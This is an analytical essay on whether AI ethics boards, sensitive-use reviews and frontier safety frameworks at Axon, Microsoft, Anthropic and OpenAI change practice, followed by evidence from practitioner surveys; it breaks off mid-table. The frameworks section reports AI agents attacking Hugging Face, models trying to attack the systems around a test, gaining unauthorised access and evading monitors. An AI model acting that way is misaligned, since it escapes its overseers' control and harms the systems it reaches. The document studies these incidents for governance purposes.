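It is unclear whether Axon would have sold face recognition for its body cameras without the board. Smith said in 2019 that the company might otherwise have gone ahead before it understood what could go wrong. But according to Biometric Update, he had already said in August 2018 that face recognition was not accurate enough for police body cameras. By then, the face recognition company Kairos had reportedly declined to work with Axon. Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also says it has chosen on ethical grounds not to use face recognition in body cameras to identify people proactively. Axon therefore probably would not have launched the product in 2019 even without the board. The board may have contributed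 mainly by turning Smith's doubts into a public commitment, which is harder to abandon quietly.

The board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media websites, but Axon rejected its advice on some other occasions, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

### A school shooting and the Taser drone

Axon's next major disagreement with its board concerned Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year considering a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. It took seriously the possibility that the drone could save lives, and it drew up safeguards, such as banning drones from firing autonomously and requiring local legislators to approve their use. In May 2022, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot.

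According to a summary by the Policing Project, the majority did not trust some police agencies to enforce the safeguards or punish officers who broke them. The board also worried about existing misuse of Tasers, including against children and restrained people. It had commissioned a review of research, which found mixed evidence on whether Tasers change how often police use force.

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras streaming in real time. Axon had not asked its ethics board about this use, and the board had warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's former chair,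 said he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

Smith said he felt compelled to make the idea public after the Uvalde school shooting, in which police waited more than an hour before killing the gunman, according to a news report on the digital newsstand Magzter. The shooting was not an AI incident, but it seems to have made one kind of harm feel urgent, as a vivid failure story does. That urgency pushed the company towards a product that its own advisers opposed. Even if a shooting shows that a school needs better protection, it can't show whether a drone with a Taser would provide it.

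Smith already had the idea before the shooting. His 2019 book *The End of Killing* included a fictional scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare centre. In 2022, Axon changed the timing and the proposed use, and became willing to bypass its board.

To support its case for the drone, Axon estimated from records of fatal police shootings that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them. The company did not answer The Markup's question about how it had done the analysis. The estimate also doesn't address the board's concern that police might use force more often if they had a drone.

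### What the resignations achieved

Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June, four days after the announcement. Axon said the same day that it was halting plans for the drone (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press). The board's vote in May had not kept Axon from announcing a much more ambitious version, but the public resignation stopped it within hours. Although members can resign only once, the ability to embarrass the company may be the strongest power of a board without a veto.

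Axon also gave up fairly little by halting the project. Smith had stressed that the company had not launched a product and that any launch was some way off. By September 2023, Axon had sold no Taser drones but was still exploring the concept in research and development, and that July it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The resignations therefore delayed the drone but did not persuade Axon to abandon it. They perhaps also changed its purpose, since Axon now spoke of public safety uses where it could save the lives of officers and the public.

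Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community representatives. The new council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice-president led it. The Markup also found that Axon seemed to have removed the old board's reports from its website. The reports remained available because the Policing Project, which ran the old board's affairs from outside the company, had also published them.

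### Axon's return to face recognition

In December 2025, six and a half years after accepting the board's advice, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. The software compared faces with a watch list of 7,065 people. Of these, 724 had at least one serious criminal warrant, and the rest had police warnings for reasons such as violence. About 50 officers wore the cameras but did not receive the matches, which trained staff reviewed later.

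In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the trial as research rather than a launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that rules for overseeing it were clearer. He also said Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause and drawn on insights from its new advisory council.

The 2019 advice was that face recognition was not *yet* good enough, so returning to it after the technology improved does not in itself break the commitment. Friedman objected that Axon had not shown the public enough evidence of the improvement. In an Associated Press report carried by the Sentinel Colorado, he called for Axon to disclose its evaluations and for legislators, rather than vendors or police, to decide whether to use the technology. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still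 reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, which was one of the old board's main concerns.

The outside checks on the trial were weak. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial. The commissioner's office warned that it had not approved the project, but the police argued that they only had to submit the assessment. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week. The chair of the city's police commission expected a report on the trial before the police took any further action.

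Axon has also moved closer to the real-time surveillance that its first board opposed. In 2026, it introduced Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to spot possible incidents (*Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026*, 2026). That October, Axon (2026) announced a body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Neither product shows that Axon will sell face recognition, but the old board would have wanted to examine both. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from that board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a backstop.

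### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft has built its review into product development instead of relying on outsiders. A team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI if a foreseeable use or misuse of its system could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first
- cause serious physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might
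- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might restrict the right to assemble

The office then works with the team on safeguards before release. Microsoft keeps a separate list of restricted uses that limits what teams may develop or deploy.

The best-documented case is Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft software that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. It could help people who have lost their speech, but it could also make fake recordings of politicians. A panel of specialists in fields such as human rights and engineering debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fully released it in February 2021 with conditions. The company has to verify that the person consented to having their voice copied, and a team that includes staff trained in its AI policies has to approve each purchase.

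Without the panel's review, Microsoft would probably have released the software earlier, with weaker safeguards and fewer limits on sales. The review did not stop scammers from cloning voices, because they can use other companies' tools.

When Microsoft announced the end of gender classification in 2022, it also said it would retire features that inferred emotions and age, so that its face analysis service would meet its Responsible AI Standard. This is fairly direct evidence that a written rule changed a product already on sale, although the public audits may also have contributed. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, the company says it has declined to build some other applications.

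The number of reviews has grown quickly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions to the sensitive-uses team since 2019, nearly a quarter of them (more than 450) from July 2025 to June 2026. More than 30% of those recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems Microsoft was building for particular customers. Over the same period, staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a separate review before release.

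These figures show that the process is in regular use, which can't be said of many published principles. But they measure how much work the reviewers did, not its results. They would be the same whether reviewers stopped 19 of the 1,900 submitted projects or 380. Even if reviewers approved every case, they could have had a large effect by adding safeguards, or no effect at all.

### Whether the principles came from earlier incidents

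Incidents helped create some of these boards. The technology companies told Reuters that around 2016 they were launching chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or bias afterwards. Microsoft set up its ethics committee in 2017, the year after Tay, and Google and IBM followed in 2018 as public scrutiny grew. The timing suggests failures made the companies more willing to pay for reviews, but it does not show which failures mattered.

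The individual decisions depended less on past AI failures. Axon's board did rely on evidence that face recognition worked worse for some groups, and Microsoft changed its rules on speech recognition after an outside study found racial gaps in accuracy. But Google's weapons pledge followed a protest about how the military might use its software, and its credit-scoring decision drew on a long history of discrimination by human lenders. Microsoft's panel was trying to prevent political deepfakes, and IBM's board preferred a less intrusive method that already existed.

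The four companies' boards stopped, delayed or restricted six products. Only the decision about Axon's face recognition clearly involved documented failures of similar AI systems. The accounts are short, so reviewers may have discussed incidents that nobody mentioned to reporters. Still, the other five cases support the argument that a company can act on a principle before anything has gone wrong.

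### The refusals nobody hears about

Defenders of ethics boards can argue that this record understates the boards' success, because companies rarely announce what they decided not to build. The public learned about Google's credit-scoring decision almost a year later, and only because Reuters asked. A company may stay quiet to protect a client's privacy or to keep competitors from learning which markets it is leaving to them. Some successes leave no record even inside the company, because a team that expects a refusal may drop an idea before submitting it.

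Because companies can keep a board's refusals secret, a short list of known refusals is not good evidence that boards do little. But companies can also keep a board's failures secret, and they are unlikely to announce that executives overruled a review or that a committee approved something harmful. Outsiders know that Axon rejected some of its board's advice because the board's members were free to say so. Microsoft's and Google's reviewers are employees, so they are less free to speak publicly. The Reuters examples also came from the executives responsible for the reviews, who had good reason to choose favorable ones.

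Because of this secrecy, the evidence may overstate or understate the effect of ethics reviews. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many proposals their reviewers approved, changed and refused, how often executives overruled them, and how many refusals the company later reversed. They could do this without identifying clients. Google, for example, explained why it had turned down the lending deal without naming the firm that wanted it.

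## Whether written safety frameworks bind AI developers

Safety frameworks show more clearly than ethics boards whether principles change practice. In a framework, the company names a test, a threshold and a consequence in advance, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its own rule. An ethics board judges each product as it comes up, and the company can usually keep the decision private. Frameworks have led Anthropic and OpenAI to build expensive safeguards and, in one case, to delay work on a model. Both companies have also reinterpreted or rewritten clauses that were becoming hard to meet.

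### From a test to a release decision

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the policy required Anthropic to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it did not yet know what stronger models would need.

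Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. The decision went roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic had already set a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It concerned help for people with fairly modest resources and expertise.
2. Staff tested the model and could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.
3. Crossing it would require two things: protection against misuse by customers, and stronger security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights.
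4. Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold and released it with both. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, receives a report on a model's automated test results and can either decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for deeper tests. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. The group then reviews a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, under the oversight of a board committee.

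Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the latest version, argues that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### What the Claude Opus 4 safeguards changed

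The release of Claude Opus 4 is fairly good evidence that a framework can change practice before anything goes wrong. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. That is the company's own account, but the dates support it. The threshold gave its engineers something to build towards, and in October 2024, seven months before the release, Anthropic published a plan for ASL-3 with four layers of protection: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a quick response to newly discovered ways around the safeguards.

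Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release, it revised the ASL-3 standard so that security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The old wording had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders under such pressure. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have been realistic, but outsiders have little reason to trust a standard that a company amends just before having to meet it.

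A more serious gap came to light in August 2026. The classifiers had covered conversations with Anthropic's customers but not those with contractors hired to rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer could notice the gap.

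Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that finding it was a reason to think similar undiscovered gaps were more likely.

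The framework thus changed the product Anthropic sold, but the same models ran without the required kind of filter elsewhere in the company's operations. Anthropic's first report on its models' risks, in February 2026, did not cover the contractor platforms. A rule about release can easily miss this exposure because the contractors were using the models to help make the product.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

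The largest disruption a framework has caused so far was OpenAI's partial pause of work on its model Astra. The pause began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

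OpenAI had also been responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so the effects of the incident and the framework need to be separated carefully. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the threshold led OpenAI to extend monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with software tools, and to apply the strictest security controls to Astra work. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet those controls.

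This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The threshold therefore changed engineering practice even though nobody had used Astra in an attack.

However, the framework's wording was stricter than OpenAI's response. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. It could argue that those controls were the required safeguards, because the clause lets OpenAI decide what the safeguards are. If so, the company can end a halt by specifying safeguards it considers sufficient.

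OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it was still working on the update. On 1 September, it judged Astra to be Critical. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI did not mention a new version of the framework in either September announcement.

OpenAI did restrict access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it published some evidence for its safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the July attack to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

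The second result is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on the release, argues that Astra may have recognised the trap. The essay accepts the Critical rating, though outside testers had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have been cautious in deciding that Astra met the Critical threshold, but more flexible about what that rating required.

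### Judging that a model has not crossed the line

A company can also avoid the consequence by finding that a model is below the threshold. This has become easier to do in good faith because the tests no longer show whether a model has passed it. Anthropic admits that models have clearly approached its thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models pass most of the quick tests, so the company cannot argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might prove it, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

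The evidence that a model is below a safety threshold can be thin. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded in its public record of policy changes that ruling this out depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

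Employees know better than most people whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 is a small sample. The decision mattered less than it might have, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the model's risks, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the same month, was the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by this rating, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said these safeguards are necessary only if the model can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI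 believed the model could not do so, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. The column that describes the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but the column that lists the safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any High cybersecurity model, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading of the requirement is therefore more natural, though OpenAI's account of its purpose is plausible. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and clarified it only in the safety report that it released with the model. Before then, an engineer who needed to know whether the safeguards were compulsory would have had to ask the people who wanted to launch the model.

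Developers sometimes hold back a model for reasons unrelated to a framework's thresholds. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, but *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the model's system card, notes that the policy did not require this. Counting every delayed model as a success for frameworks would therefore overstate their effect.

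### Late tests and missing reports

Companies have missed smaller requirements too. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and used one set of tests that wasn't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of these lapses had created much risk.

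After running tests three days late, Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. The argument is reasonable, and few companies would have admitted to a three-day delay, but the change also relaxed the deadline Anthropic had missed.

OpenAI's framework promises to publish test results for "major deployments", which leaves the company some discretion. In April 2025, it was criticized for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a company applied its framework and found nothing or did not apply it.

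### What the revisions tightened and loosened

Anthropic and OpenAI made the following changes in 2025 and 2026. Some revisions did both.

| Revision | Tightened | Loosened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources | – | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Gave AI self-improvement its own category; set criteria for which dangers to track | Dropped persuasion; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm; a rival's release would limit what its own safeguards could achieve |
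| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | Excluded more kinds of insider from ASL-3 security | Described as minor |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Required a risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review | Replaced some firm commitments with public goals | One company could not meet the highest requirements alone |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | – | None given in its summary |
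| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | – | Raised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

OpenAI can use its clause about rivals only if it confirms that the rival's release has happened, says publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported another change, that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. It had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

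*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible and praised the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it also argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the biggest change. In the 2025 version, in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry. The new goals for Anthropic's own safety work are targets, and the company will publicly grade itself on them.

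Anthropic gave three reasons for not keeping its promise. First, its tests could not provide clear enough evidence that a model was dangerous to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

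*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts much of this. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right, but the first concedes that the original policy could bind Anthropic only so far. The firm promise lasted while the required safeguards were within Anthropic's means, and the company dropped it before reaching the levels where they might not be.

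The rewritten weapons threshold is harder to defend. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but under the old wording the same finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold.

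Google DeepMind's recent revisions mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Version 3.1 (April 2026) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, raised a security standard, and added a governance section, which the outside analysis found thin.

### What twelve companies have promised

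METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 describe how the company may update its policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development; those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI don't. Seven cover drawing out a model's full ability in tests. If tests don't do this, a model can appear to be safely below a threshold when it isn't.

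| Element | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| Process for updating the policy | 12 of 12 |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 |
| How often to test | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| Drawing out full ability in tests | 7 of 12 |

The table compares what companies wrote and doesn't show whether they followed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have every element in the table, but the disputes over Codex and Astra still happened. The table is more useful for showing what a company cannot be held to. For example, xAI had published no conditions for a halt, so nobody can accuse it of ignoring them.

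### Rules for disasters that have not happened

The main argument for frameworks is that some failures are too severe to learn from afterwards. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only if it would be immediate or irreversible. A threshold based on what a model can do gives engineers something to measure before anyone has used the model to do harm, and this worked for Claude Opus 4 and Astra.

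The drawback is that a company gets very little feedback on whether it chose the right threshold. If no one uses Claude to make a weapon, the classifiers may have stopped an attacker, or no one may have tried. Incidents can supply some of this feedback. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because its models and those of other companies had recently gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests. People inside the company disagreed about the decision. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but news of such incidents had made it less sure of its reasoning. McGregor hoped an incident archive would have roughly this effect.

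Critics object that the company sets the rule, runs the test and can amend both. Competition makes this worse. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI was pausing some work while Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that both were preparing to go public. Neither company had a way to make the other wait. One of the people who developed the idea behind these policies recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was originally meant to force developers to work urgently on reducing risks. That can succeed even if the company would never accept a long halt, because engineers who expect to hit a threshold will try to have the safeguards ready.

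Since January 2026, large developers that break their own published frameworks have risked a fine under California's SB 53. The Midas Project could therefore present the Codex dispute as a possible violation of the law. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. But the law lets companies choose and amend their plans, which Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described as a very low floor.

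Companies may also be able to limit which promises the law covers. Anthropic addresses the legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose in May, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If courts treat only the compliance documents as binding, a company could break its more ambitious promises without penalty.

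Amendments would be less suspicious if a company applied a looser threshold only to models it had not yet started to test. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have reworded its weapons threshold in May 2026, but it would have had to judge its existing models by the old one.

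## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

In interviews, staff can describe choices nobody wrote down, such as skipping a test to meet a launch date, while safety frameworks and postmortems contain only what a company chose to publish. Staff often say that an incident, a company policy or a law got responsible AI work started. But they also say the work depends on whether anyone has the time, authority and incentive to do it, which may matter more than either incidents or principles.

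### A review of 161 studies

The broadest summary of this research is the review by Deng and colleagues. They looked for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that used interviews, surveys or similar methods with people who build AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

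| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (questioning people as they work) | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024, and some papers used more than one method. Researchers mostly asked people about their work rather than watching them do it, so these studies are better evidence of the reasons people give than of what they decide or do.

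The number of papers behind each finding also varies a great deal.

| Finding | Papers cited |
|---|---|
| Companies give responsible AI work low priority | More than 120 |
| Staff lack the knowledge or training for it | More than 120 |
| Guidance and tools do not fit the work | More than 100 |
| Companies are adopting formal internal policies | 10 |
| Some teams now have their own fairness testing procedures | 7 |
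| Teams keep internal records of failures | 4 |
| Early fairness testing mostly followed public incidents or one person's advocacy | 3 |

Where Deng and colleagues cite few papers for a finding, those papers may be only examples. The large numbers also need careful interpretation, because they count papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it, and researchers often ask practitioners about obstacles. Still, the evidence that staff lack support is much broader than the evidence about what first prompted them to act.

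### What changed after 2022

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed their products raised no such issues. Later studies describe more organised work.

| Activity | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Many participants had never done any | Some teams have set procedures, and some consider bias when deciding what to build |
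| Explaining a model's output | Team members improvised | Some companies have formal requirements and internal audits |
| Documentation | Often missing | Particular staff are responsible for it, and some employers include it in performance targets |
| Free fairness toolkits | Many participants had never used one | Some teams use them regularly |

If these accounts are accurate, they describe a change in practice, not just in awareness. But the earlier and later studies mostly interviewed different people, and the later ones include more people in specialised roles. If one team in ten tested for fairness throughout the period, researchers who interviewed 20 randomly chosen developers in 2020 would expect to find about two who did it. If they interviewed 20 fairness specialists in 2024, nearly all would describe routine testing, even though the share of teams that test hadn't changed. Hiring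 those specialists is itself a change, but a smaller one than the interviews might suggest.

Survey results are also hard to compare over time. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Oldfield in which a larger share of practitioners considered fairness an important concern than in a 2019 survey, but the two surveys differed in design and in how they recruited people.

Repeat interviews avoid some of this. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part in both rounds and perceived a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience with it.

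This is better evidence that attitudes changed, but it can't show why, because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and the developers were three years further into their careers. Vaast also emphasises that developers often face reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. So a developer who has become more aware of an ethical problem may be no closer to knowing what to build.

### Scandals created jobs and budgets

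Technology companies often create ethics jobs because of a scandal. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California, most of whom had ethics as part of their formal role. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed. Metcalf and colleagues trace that pressure to a series of crises, including racial bias in face recognition and the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

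The phrase "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" is Metcalf and colleagues' own description of how companies tend to steer their decisions, not an instruction that an employee reported. Deng and colleagues misread the study when they cite it as evidence that companies explicitly instructed staff to work this way rather than look for harmful biases. The study does support the claim that companies reacted to scandals.

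Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, based on interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI. Most commonly, the interviewees' companies made decisions about it only in response to external pressure. Some had begun looking for problems before they caused harm, but this was not yet widespread.

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that staff use other companies' failures. In 2023, the researchers asked 16 practitioners from 13 companies what had led their employers to give responsible AI higher priority. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". A few mentioned the AI Incident Database.

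McGregor hoped people would use the archive to persuade colleagues, and these interviews suggest that some do. However, the practitioners mostly described winning support from colleagues and managers, which comes before adding a test. An executive who reads about a biased hiring tool might approve a fairness team, but that team still has to work out how its own product could fail. The study also focused on strategies that had worked, so it probably includes fewer cases where a failure story persuaded nobody.

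Three participants found it most persuasive to combine an account of a user's experience with a number. They often found the account easier to produce than the number, because fairness is hard to measure.

Fear of publicity can also discourage responsible AI work. One participant's company was doing this work but avoided any visible changes, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Such a company might still run a bias test in private, but would be reluctant to publish the results or add a feature that drew attention to the problem.

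Another drawback, according to Metcalf and colleagues, is that companies learn about each other's scandals but rarely about harmful products a competitor decided not to launch. As a result, they tend to prepare for the same extreme cases and share the same blind spots. For example, every company might test its face recognition on darker skin after the *Gender Shades* audit, while none checks whether its customer service software handles complaints as well in Spanish as in English.

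Some teams have also started learning from their own failures. Four recent papers in Deng and colleagues' review describe practitioners who record incidents reported by users and build internal databases of model failures. Other practitioners work with customer service staff to bring users' reports into formal audits. These records could be more useful than news stories, because they concern the team's own product and engineers may still have the logs. But engineers at the space research centre also had records of old problems and seldom consulted them, so having a database is weak evidence that a team has changed its tests.

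### Policies and laws made staff aware

Many practitioners in the United States and Britain first encountered responsible AI through company policies and public debate. In several studies, they said they realised it mattered when their employer introduced a policy. European practitioners more often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Australians mentioned their government's AI Ethics Principles. Principles, including some that no regulator enforces, therefore seem to raise awareness.

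Comparing privacy with fairness suggests that enforcement helps. Both appear in most published sets of AI principles, but privacy was covered by a broad law earlier. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy consistently ranked first, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied between surveys. Privacy may also rank higher because it is an older concern and easier to define, so the law is probably only part of the explanation.

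Staff can also use a principle as an argument. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said that if a chief executive writes in a letter that the company believes in rigour and quality, an employee can present responsible AI work as a way of meeting that goal. Another found it easier to argue for the work after the company added a focus on users to its official values. A very general principle can also become a procedure. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, an employee of a business software company had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for screening out problematic clients.

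More often, practitioners struggle to make that translation. Over 100 papers in the review report that responsible AI policies, processes or tools are too abstract or do not fit particular products and stages of work. A survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations had trouble using guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to specific stages of development. The 100 papers also include complaints about software tools, so the figure is not a count of failed principles.

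Some practitioners also lack training in fairness methods. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting information about sex from the data, although a model can often infer sex from other details. In another, many participants applied all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then chose some to argue that their model was fair.

This is easy to do even without calculation errors. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women meet the employer's definition of qualified. A model selects exactly those 75 people.

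| Measure | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
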